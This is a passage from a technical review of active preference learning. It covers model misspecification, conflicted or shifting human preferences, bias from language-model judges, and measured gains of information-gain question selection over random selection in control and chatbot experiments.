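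Σ over pairs: (share of comparisons on that pair) × KL(true choice probability ‖ model's choice probability)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If people follow Bradley–Terry, the model can bring every term to zero, and the shares stop mattering once there is enough data. Otherwise the best fit depends on which pairs the learner asked about. In the robot example, θ = +1 costs 2.72 nats on each fast-or-slow comparison and nothing on the other kind, while θ = −1 costs 0.46 nats on each medium-or-slow comparison. With the home's mixture of questions, the averages are 0.27 for θ = +1 and 0.42 for θ = −1. With only fast-or-slow questions, they are 2.72 and 0.

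Pukdee and colleagues checked the result in a simulation with 16 items. They generated choices from a Bradley–Terry model, then from a version altered so that no Bradley–Terry model could fit it. The fitted rewards approached the same target in both cases. With 131,072 comparisons, the predicted choice probabilities were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points in the first case and 6.6 in the second.

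*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) measures how much worse a model predicts after training on actively chosen data than the best model in its class. It begins with ordinary regression, in which a learner fits a straight line or another polynomial to measurements. The information score of a measurement then depends on where the learner takes it, not on earlier results. A learner fitting a line to a curve could therefore choose all its measurement locations in advance, and no result would redirect it to places where the line fits badly.

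In their analysis, the bias grows as the model class moves further from the truth and shrinks when the learner assumes noisier observations. They report the same pattern in a simulated preference-learning experiment. In the robot example, though, assuming more noise wouldn't help. With a lower β, fast-or-slow is still the more informative question, and the learner just takes longer to become sure of the wrong answer.

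Tang and colleagues split the squared prediction error into three parts. If the best model in the class is off by a at some point, and the learned model is off from that best model by b, then

(a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The learner can't change a, but its choice of data affects b and therefore the last term. If a = 1, the error is 4 when b = 1 and 0 when b = −1. The error is largest when the data pushes the fit in the same direction as the model's own error.

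### Simulated moral preferences

Moral judgements are unlikely to fit a simple choice model. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier study in which people decided which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 comparisons on each of ten days, and many weighted the patients' features differently from one session to the next. On some of the repeated comparisons, 10% to 18% of answers differed from the person's usual choice.

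Keswani and colleagues simulated 50 people per setting, with 3 to 15 features and up to 50 comparisons each. They chose questions at random, by BALD with the probit formula and a linear reward, or by picking the comparison that looked closest to a tie. They then trained the same kind of linear classifier on each method's answers and tested it on 1,000 new comparisons. When every assumption held, both active methods beat random questions. The table shows BALD's results when one assumption failed.

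| Failed assumption | Simulated person | BALD compared with random questions |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences are stable | 5 features, one change of weights | Usually better again within 10 to 20 questions |
| | 10 features, change after 20 or 30 questions | Often similar or worse for the remaining questions |
| The reward model is right | Follows if-then rules, few features | Similar or worse |
| | Follows if-then rules, many features | Slightly better after 30 questions |
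| | Uses features the learner can't see | Lead shrinks as the number of hidden features grows |
| Noise is limited | Makes a random error on each gap | Better, even when the errors are large |
| | Redraws their weights for each question | About the same, unless the redrawing is slight |

A late change in the chooser's preference weights hurts an active learner because Bayes' rule gives the outdated answers full weight. The learner is then confident in the old weights, as it is after misleading demonstrations, so it takes longer to ask about the ones that changed.

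The last two rows show that information gain works better under some kinds of unexpected noise than others. A Gaussian error on the gap has the shape that the probit formula assumes, even if its size differs. BALD kept its lead under this mild mismatch, as did the rules of Canal and colleagues when their simulated noise differed from what the learner assumed. Redrawn weights are a harder case because they produce an error proportional to the difference between the options, so the large differences that information gain favours don't make the answers more reliable.

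Keswani and colleagues conclude that designers should be cautious with active learning for moral preferences, and their results support this. But they did not test real people, so the experiments can't show how often these failures occur or how severe they are.

### People whose own values conflict

A person can also have stable values that pull in different directions. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, describe such a person by two quantities. If Δ_j is the difference between the options on priority j and ω_j is that priority's weight, then

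total evidence r = Σ ω_j |Δ_j|

net evidence κ = Σ ω_j Δ_j

The person is indifferent if the total evidence r is below a threshold, and conflicted if the net evidence κ is smaller in absolute value than a fixed fraction of r. Suppose two priorities each have weight 0.5, and the first option is better by 0.6 on one and worse by 0.5 on the other. The total evidence is 0.55 and the net evidence is 0.05, or 9% of the total, so the person is conflicted if the fraction is 25%. Bradley–Terry uses only the net evidence. At β = 10, it predicts that this person picks the first option 62% of the time, the same as for someone who sees a weighted advantage of 0.05 and no disadvantage.

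Flanigan and Si simulated 40 people with five priorities. Their learner assumed the Bradley–Terry model and selected questions by BALD. When forced to choose while conflicted or indifferent, the simulated people answered at random, followed their most important priority, or picked the option more like themselves. Otherwise their answers followed Bradley–Terry. The learner stopped once its estimated weights had barely changed for five rounds. Flanigan and Si then measured how much a rule based on those weights lost when choosing among five candidates, as a share of what was at stake.

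| How the person answers when undecided | Average loss | Worst-case loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tosses a coin | 0.5% | 21% |
| Follows the top priority | 1.1% | 17% |
| Picks the more similar option | 2.6% | 39% |

The average losses are small, so the learned rule is good enough for most decisions. The learned weights were less accurate, with an error of 14% to 24% of the largest possible, compared with a negligible error when people followed Bradley–Terry throughout. When people fell back on their top priority, the learner overweighted it in 38 of 40 runs, and when they favoured options like themselves, the weights shifted towards their own features in 35 of 40. The errors matter if someone reads the weights as a statement of what the person values. The stopping rule did not detect these errors because it measured only whether the estimate had settled.

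The experiment had no group that received random questions, so it doesn't show how much of the error came from BALD. If choosers answered at random instead of considering the options, a passive learner would make errors too.

Some priorities never affect the answer to a comparison, whichever comparison the learner selects. Flanigan and Si give an example with two equal benefits to share between two people. The person answering mainly wants each to get one, and slightly favours a family member. The fair way to give the first benefit depends on who gets the second, so the answer to a question about the first benefit alone reflects only the family preference. The learner therefore gives both benefits to the family member. If the family preference has 10% of the weight, this loses 0.85 on a scale where the worst possible rule loses 0.90. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases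 can't identify the weight of such a priority, and they suggest asking people to state their priorities in words.

### Widening the model

The most direct fix is to let the learner consider more kinds of people. Suppose the robot gives a 10% probability to a third hypothesis, that the person prefers medium speed, and divides the rest between the original two. It still asks about fast and slow first. After two answers of "slow", repeating the question is expected to give less than 0.01 bits of information, while asking about medium and slow is expected to give about 0.10. The robot therefore asks about medium and slow next, which exposes the mistake.

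The designer has to either think of the missing hypothesis or use a model flexible enough to contain it. In the simulations of *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026), which uses preferences to tune a robot, a linear reward model stopped improving before it reached 10% error, while a Gaussian process kept improving. But a more flexible model has more unknowns, and active selection can struggle when there are many. Choosing questions by mutual information brought the error down to 10% after about 563 answers, compared with 958 for random questions, but it took more answers than random selection in the setting with the most dimensions.

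A flexible noise model can also slow learning. Flanigan and Si replaced the logistic curve with a mixture of Gaussians, which can take many shapes. This slowed learning when people were forced to choose, but made almost no difference when they could report that they were conflicted or indifferent.

Letting people report indecision was the more effective change. At an intermediate level of indecision, the total error in the weights fell below 0.05 after about 25 questions and reached 0.014 after 100. After 100 forced choices, the error was 0.16, even though those simulated people followed Bradley–Terry perfectly. When people could report indecision but the learner discarded those reports, the error was 0.34. Discarding them is risky because the questions people can't answer are not a random sample.

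These gains assume that people report indecision accurately. Flanigan and Si acknowledge that people might overuse this option because it takes less effort. The learner didn't need the thresholds in advance, since it learned them along with the weights with almost no loss of speed.

Keswani and colleagues suggest discarding a person's first answers or giving older ones less weight when preferences change. Both methods waste good answers if the person's preferences were stable. Most of their remedies require some advance knowledge of what has gone wrong.

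### Random questions as a check

A learner can draw some questions at random from the choices it will face, set them aside, and compare the answers with its predictions. Twenty such questions would expose the robot's mistake. About 18 would compare medium and slow, and the person would pick medium in about 13 of those, while the model predicts about 5. Smaller errors take more answers to distinguish from chance, about 400 if the predictions are off by 5 percentage points.

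Even with the random answers added to the rest of the data, the robot's fit would still favour θ = −1 unless about 95% of all its questions were random. A learner can instead weight each answer by how common that kind of question is in use, relative to how often it was asked. This recovers the fit that random questions would have given, but a few heavily weighted answers determine the result, so the estimate is noisy.

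Including random questions also limits the prediction error. Tang and colleagues give an upper bound on this error that is proportional to the largest ratio between a question's frequency in use and its frequency in training. If a fifth of the training questions are drawn at random from the choices in use, that ratio can't exceed 5. If the learner never asks some kind of question that comes up in use, the ratio has no limit. They also propose a selection score with added terms that favor representative data and data likely to offset the model's error. In their experiments it beat scores without the offsetting term, but it requires a known target distribution and a guess at the best model in the class.

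Some checks for a wrong model need no extra questions. *Asking Smarter Questions* describes robots that estimate how well any of their hypotheses explains a person's input and flag input they can't explain. This check would not have helped in the example with three speeds, where θ = −1 explained every answer.

Pukdee and colleagues propose another test for language-model data. If the preferred and rejected responses to a prompt are statistically independent, a Bradley–Terry model can represent the preferences. Strong dependence, for example when someone wrote the better response by editing the worse one, is a warning sign. But independence is sufficient, not necessary, and active selection breaks it even when people follow Bradley–Terry perfectly. If a learner only compares A with B and C with D, then whenever A is preferred, B must be the rejected response. The test is therefore better suited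 to randomly paired data.

### Biased language-model judges

Developers often replace some human annotators with language models that act as judges, and these judges have biases of their own. A common precaution is to calibrate the judge against human answers on a reference set. Du, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Design for Active Preference Learning with Biased LLM Judges*, show how active selection can undo this. Let δ(z) be the judge's probability of choosing the first answer in comparison z, minus the human probability, and let X(z) be the difference between the two answers' features. The pull of the bias on the learned reward is

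b = average of δ(z) X(z) over the comparisons the learner asked

The error from a judge's bias can be zero on the reference set and large on the selected one. Suppose two kinds of comparison are equally common in the reference set, both have a feature difference of 1, and people are indifferent between the answers in both. The judge picks the first answer 60% of the time in one kind and 40% in the other, so the biases cancel and the fitted gap is zero. If the learner draws 90% of its comparisons from the first kind, the judge picks the first answer 58% of the time overall, and the learner infers a gap of 0.32 even though people are indifferent.

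Du and colleagues' remedy, nuisance-adjusted optimal design (NAOD), models the judge's log-odds as the human reward gap plus a bias term with its own unknown weights. It then counts only the information about the reward that remains after estimating the bias:

effective information = A − C D⁻¹ Cᵀ

A is the information about the reward, D is the information about the bias, and C measures how much the two overlap. If higher-reward answers are always longer, and the judge may favour length, then C is large and the comparison gives little information about the reward. NAOD also gives more weight to errors in the reward that would change the chatbot's behaviour.

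The test used 49,635 Chatbot Arena comparisons and 17 language-model judges. The learner obtained 32 to 512 human labels and 256 to 1,024 judge labels, with 15 random splits of the data for each of the 15 combinations of label counts. Regret here is the loss from a policy based on the learned reward, measured against a reward fitted to separate human data.

| Selection rule | Regret (thousandths) | Human choices predicted correctly |
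|---|---|---|
| No new labels | 8.86 | 57.82% |
| Predictive entropy | 13.42 | 57.10% |
| Random | 4.88 | 58.22% |
| Same design without the bias adjustment | 2.81 | 58.21% |
| D-opt | 2.45 | 58.19% |
| NAOD | 1.99 | 58.27% |

Predictive entropy did worse than collecting no labels at all. NAOD had 29% less regret than the same design without the adjustment, and less than half the regret of random selection. But it predicted human choices only 0.05 percentage points better than random selection did, so most of the gain depends on treating the fitted reward as the standard. D-opt, which ignores the judge's bias when choosing questions, also beat random selection on regret. Every method tested fitted the final reward with a model that included this bias, so the results don't show how badly active selection would do if the learner ignored the bias altogether.

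The adjustment needs a good description of the bias. Du and colleagues learned theirs from 8,575 earlier comparisons with both human and judge labels, which they did not count in the budgets. They show that the expected loss is approximately

Φ / n + C_P / m

where n is the number of new judge labels and m is the number of earlier comparisons used to learn the bias. NAOD lowers Φ but can raise C_P, the cost of describing the bias wrongly. In a simulation with 960 new judge labels, NAOD did worse than the unadjusted design when earlier data was scarce. The two were level when there were about as many earlier comparisons as new labels, and NAOD was ahead when there were twice as many.

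## Measured gains over random selection in large reward models

When the reward model is a neural network, the learner can't calculate an exact posterior over the network's weights, so it approximates one. It usually does this with an ensemble or with dropout, which switches off a random part of the network on each pass so that repeated passes give different rewards. The accuracy of the information score depends on this approximation. Researchers test the score by comparing a learner that uses it to choose comparisons with one that draws them at random, giving both the same number of labels. The reported savings range from two-thirds of the labels to none.

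### Simulated control tasks

Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023), in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, compared information gain, committee votes and random choice as ways of choosing comparisons for a learner that works only from recorded movements. The learner picks pairs of short clips, asks which is better and trains a reward network on the answers. It then trains a controller on the recordings, using the network's rewards. An ensemble of seven networks or 30 dropout passes approximated the posterior.

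On 12 of the benchmark's 17 tasks, controllers trained with every reward set to zero or to one constant did about as well as controllers trained on the true reward. Better questions can't help on such tasks, so the main comparison used the other five. In the table, 100 is the score of a controller trained on the true reward, 0 is the score of a random controller, and each figure averages three runs.

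| Task | Random | Ensemble votes | Ensemble information gain | Dropout information gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small maze | 78.2 | 93.5 | 89.2 | 61.3 |
| Medium maze | 71.6 | 86.4 | 71.0 | 44.4 |
| HalfCheetah (a running robot) | 96.1 | 113.7 | 100.6 | 91.7 |
| Flow Merge (motorway traffic) | 110.1 | 89.0 | 92.1 | 84.2 |
| Kitchen | 79.6 | 105.0 | 158.8 | 65.4 |
| Average | 87.1 | 97.5 | 102.3 | 69.4 |

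The learner had 10 labels in the small maze, 15 in the medium one and 200 in HalfCheetah. Ensemble information gain has the best average, but its whole lead comes from the kitchen task, where the true reward earned a raw score of only 0.3, so small differences become large percentages. Without that task, information gain averages 88, random choice 89 and votes 96. The paper's discussion states that votes beat random choice on all five tasks, but votes scored lower than random choice on Flow Merge.

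These results provide little evidence about the noise term in information gain, because a program answered the questions and always preferred the clip with the higher true reward. When the chooser never errs, vote entropy is the correct information score, and the Bradley–Terry version wrongly subtracts a term for noise.

The controllers' scores are also a poor measure of how much the learner found out. After ten rounds of questions, dropout information gain predicted held-out preferences better than random choice on five of the six tasks where Shin and colleagues measured accuracy, including Flow Merge, where it was right 89% of the time against 84%. Yet the controllers trained with it did worse than those from random choice on every task in the table. Replacing the algorithm that trains the controller also changed the ranking of the methods. Selection by votes then fell below random choice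 in both mazes, scoring 55 against 87 and 33 against 41, while ensemble information gain scored 100 and 115.

Six people then each answered 100 random questions to teach the medium maze's goal, and each method trained on 15 of those answers. Random choice averaged a raw score of 119.8, compared with 117.3 for votes and 116.8 for ensemble information gain. Shin and colleagues attribute this to the small pool. But when they combined everyone's answers into a pool of 600, votes only matched random choice and information gain scored 19 points lower, so pool size can't be the whole explanation.

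### Information gain over 200 directions

PreferenceEKF, the method in Zhou and Biyik's *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026), improves the network's posterior by restricting its weights to a subspace. It trains the network on eight labelled pairs and uses the weight changes during training to define 200 directions. The learner then keeps a Gaussian belief over 200 numbers, one per direction, instead of over the full network's weights (about 5,000 on a task such as HalfCheetah).

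After each answer, an extended Kalman filter updates this belief in one step, without revisiting earlier answers, by replacing the Bradley–Terry curve with a straight line at the current estimate. To score a pair, the learner draws 100 sets of weights from the belief and averages over them with the sampling formula that Bıyık and colleagues used for linear rewards.

The main test covered 12 simulated control tasks with 12 runs each. The learner chose 60 pairs from a pool of 150,000 after the first eight. Simulated answers were wrong 5% to 15% of the time. The score was the log-likelihood of 3,000 held-out comparisons, averaged over the whole run. The table gives each learner's score relative to PreferenceEKF with chosen questions. The other learners' figures come from adding and subtracting the differences that Zhou and Biyik report.

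| Posterior | Questions chosen by information gain | Random questions | Gain from choosing | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreferenceEKF | 0 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 0.077 |
| Random-walk sampling of the last layer | −0.01 | −0.04 | 0.03 | < 0.001 |
| Ensemble of five networks | −0.05 | −0.17 | 0.12 | < 0.001 |
| Laplace approximation | −0.21 | −0.25 | 0.04 | 0.011 |
| Dropout | −0.25 | −0.23 | −0.02 | 0.825 |

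A gain of 0.12 multiplies the typical probability that the model gives to the recorded answer by about 1.13, for example raising it from 60% to 68%. A gain of 0.01 multiplies it by 1.01. According to one appendix, choosing questions helped all five learners, but the paper's tests support this for only three.

The quality of the posterior mattered more than the choice of questions. PreferenceEKF with random questions beat the ensemble with selected questions by about 0.04. The ensemble gained the most from selection partly because it had the most room to improve. Zhou and Biyik suggest that methods trained by ordinary gradient descent overfit the eight starting labels, and that well-chosen questions can correct this. A large gain over random selection may therefore reflect a weak learner as much as a good criterion, so a fair test should include the best available learner with random questions.

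A mismatch between how PreferenceEKF selects questions and how it updates on the answers may also limit its gain. Its selection score accounts for the full Bradley–Terry noise, but its filter assumes a variance of 0.07 for every answer. The answer to a 50:50 question has a variance of 0.25, so the filter treats answers to close questions as much more reliable than they are.

Information gain still did better than the study's other two criteria, committee votes and predictive entropy. With either of those, neither of the two best posteriors beat its own version with random selection. But information gain's advantage did not carry over to the controllers trained on the learned rewards, which performed about equally well whichever posterior had supplied the reward.

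### Human judgements of text

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*, report the largest reductions in labeling on human preference data. They found that selecting only by the preference model's uncertainty produced redundant labels, which usually happens when each pair is scored separately. If the model is unsure how people judge summaries of relationship advice, every such prompt ranks near the top and the learner requests labels for them together.

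Melo and colleagues report that their method, BAL-PM, needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection on two human preference datasets. BAL-PM adds a second term to the uncertainty score, the entropy of the prompts acquired so far, measured in the language model's own feature space. A prompt from a crowded region adds little to this entropy and one from an empty region adds a lot, so the method selects more varied prompts. Because the term depends only on prompts, it still works where the uncertainty estimates are poor. However, it favours unusual prompts whether they are useful or irrelevant, and it isn't part of the mutual information. A joint batch score would penalise overlap within the batch directly, but would require more computation.

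Zhao and Jun's methods concentrate on pairs whose winner is still in doubt, and they support them with both a guarantee and experiments. Their main algorithm spreads its questions to minimise the largest ratio of a pair's remaining uncertainty to its gap. With high probability, it predicts the winner of every pair correctly. The main term in the number of labels it needs is proportional to ρ*, the square of that minimised ratio.

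They also prove that no equally reliable method can succeed with far fewer labels when the reward gaps are moderate. If no gap exceeds 3, the lower bound is within a factor of about 2.8 of ρ*, ignoring the constants and logarithms in the algorithm's bound. If gaps reach 6, the factor is about 50.

The guarantee doesn't give a usable label budget. For 100 pairs with 15 features, gaps of at most 1 and a 5% risk of error, their formula requires about six million labels for the warm-up phase alone, whereas the version they ran on such a problem used 75.

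Their other method is a greedy rule that is easier to run on a neural network's features. It asks about the pair with the largest value of

(width of the confidence interval for the gap) − |estimated gap|

where the width runs from the estimate to one end of the interval. The test used Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data, in which people had compared chatbot answers. A frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, Gemma 2, turned each text into features, and the learner trained only a linear reward on top. It requested labels in batches of 50. Zhao and Jun repeated the experiment over 50 random splits of the data and compared the rule with random choice and four active methods.

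The greedy rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than every other method tested, though the paper shows the margins only as curves. D-optimal design did well early but then stalled. Choosing the pair closest to a tie started slowly but eventually came close to the greedy rule. The data have one fixed label per pair, so the learner couldn't get a new label for the same pair, although the theory allows this.

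In a second test, each learned reward picked the best of eight answers to each of 1,000 new prompts, and two large reward models judged the picks. The greedy rule scored higher than all five rival methods, with its smallest lead over D-optimal design, but some of the confidence intervals included zero. The paper divides each lead by the rival method's gain over picking an answer at random, so a small lead looks large if that gain was small.

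Always labeling the pair closest to a tie can do worse than random selection. In an artificial problem with 60 easy pairs that varied in many directions and 40 hard pairs that all varied along the same one, this rule used its labels on the hard pairs, which gave little information about the other directions. It established the winner for fewer pairs than any other method, including random selection. A simplified version of Zhao and Jun's main algorithm did best, but the experiments used 10,048 and 20,000 labels for 100 pairs, enough for at least 100 labels per pair, and no one collects preference data for a chatbot that densely.

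### A null result in online training

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Lee and colleagues tested selection during direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. In the online version, the chatbot being trained writes the answers that a judge compares. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters on 10,000 examples per dataset, with three runs per setting. Reward models and members of OpenAI's GPT-5 family judged the answers. They measured how often the same judge preferred the trained model's answers to those of the model it started from.

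The selection method first kept the prompts on which the chatbot's answers had the highest entropy. From these, it took the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward, a score that compares how likely the trained model and the starting model are to write an answer.

Neither step measures information about the judge's preferences. The entropy in the first step measures how varied the chatbot's writing is. The formula, as the paper writes it, sums over every word, so it favours prompts that draw long answers. The second step favours comparisons whose outcome the model predicts with confidence. Among the five plate-carrying queries, it would choose Q4, which provides no information, and rank Q2 last, tied with the pair of identical movements. Shen and colleagues tested a similar rule, Maxdiff, which did worse than their approximation to information gain.

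Random choice had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 settings, including all six with a GPT-5 judge:

| Data | Chatbot | Judge | Random | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| General instructions | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
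| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |

In the first three rows, the chatbot trained with the filter performed about as well as it did before training. The filter also lengthened each cycle of selection and training from 9 seconds to 181. The extra time matters when a program supplies the labels, but less when people do.

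Win rates from the weaker judges are hard to interpret. In one run, Gemma-2B's win rate rose above 70% while its answers gradually gave way to empty text. Oh and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. On the harmlessness data with two of the reward models as judges, Gemma-2B lost 10 and 12 points on average with random choice and almost none with the filter. They suggest that the filter may stabilise fragile models. But on the instruction data, Llama-3.2-3B lost 9 points with the filter and gained one with random choice. The spread of these results suggests that about one run in three collapsed, and three runs per setting are too few to show which method causes more collapses.

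Oh and colleagues note that they tested only one selection method. Their result is good evidence against this filter, but it applies to expected information gain only if their explanation is right.

### Pretrained models, varied pools and crowds

They argue that a random sample is enough because a pretrained chatbot needs little steering and its own answers are already a rich source of comparisons. The win rates don't fit this well. With GPT-5 judges on the instruction data, random selection reached only 53% to 58%, which left room for improvement. The training set-up may have limited the gains, but in that case the test was unlikely to show a benefit from any criterion. BAL-PM and Zhao and Jun's greedy rule both used features from pretrained language models and still beat random selection, so pretraining alone doesn't remove the gains.

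Gains over random selection can be smaller when a learner needs few labels, because there are fewer labels to save. In HalfCheetah, Shin and colleagues found that choosing comparisons by ensemble votes gave a smaller gain over random choice when the learner started with 25 or 100 labels than when it started with 50. They suggest that 25 labels were too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 were enough without any selection.

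For selection to help, the pool also has to contain questions that are much better than the average one. Of the five plate-carrying queries, the best provides 0.725 bits and a random pick provides 0.18 bits on average. If all the candidates were variants of Q3, selection would be no better than a random pick. One chatbot's answers to one prompt are often closer to that case than a pool of 150,000 pairs of movement clips is, which may be another reason that selection helped little in the online test.

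Labels from several people cause a different problem. Zhou and Biyik also ran their five learners on labels from a crowd of human annotators, and choosing questions by information gain didn't beat random choice for any of them. They attribute this to the mixture of preferences. Suppose half the annotators prefer speed and half prefer clearance, but the learner assumes a single person. The answers to Q2 are split, so the learner's belief swings back and forth. Q2 scores highest of the five queries whatever the belief is, so the learner keeps asking it, even though no single preference fits the answers. Random selection would also collect answers to the other four queries.

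Careless annotators could also have erased the gain, and the experiment can't distinguish carelessness from mixed preferences. If mixed preferences are the cause, more labels won't help until the learner can represent more than one reward, as Myers and colleagues' learner did using rankings.
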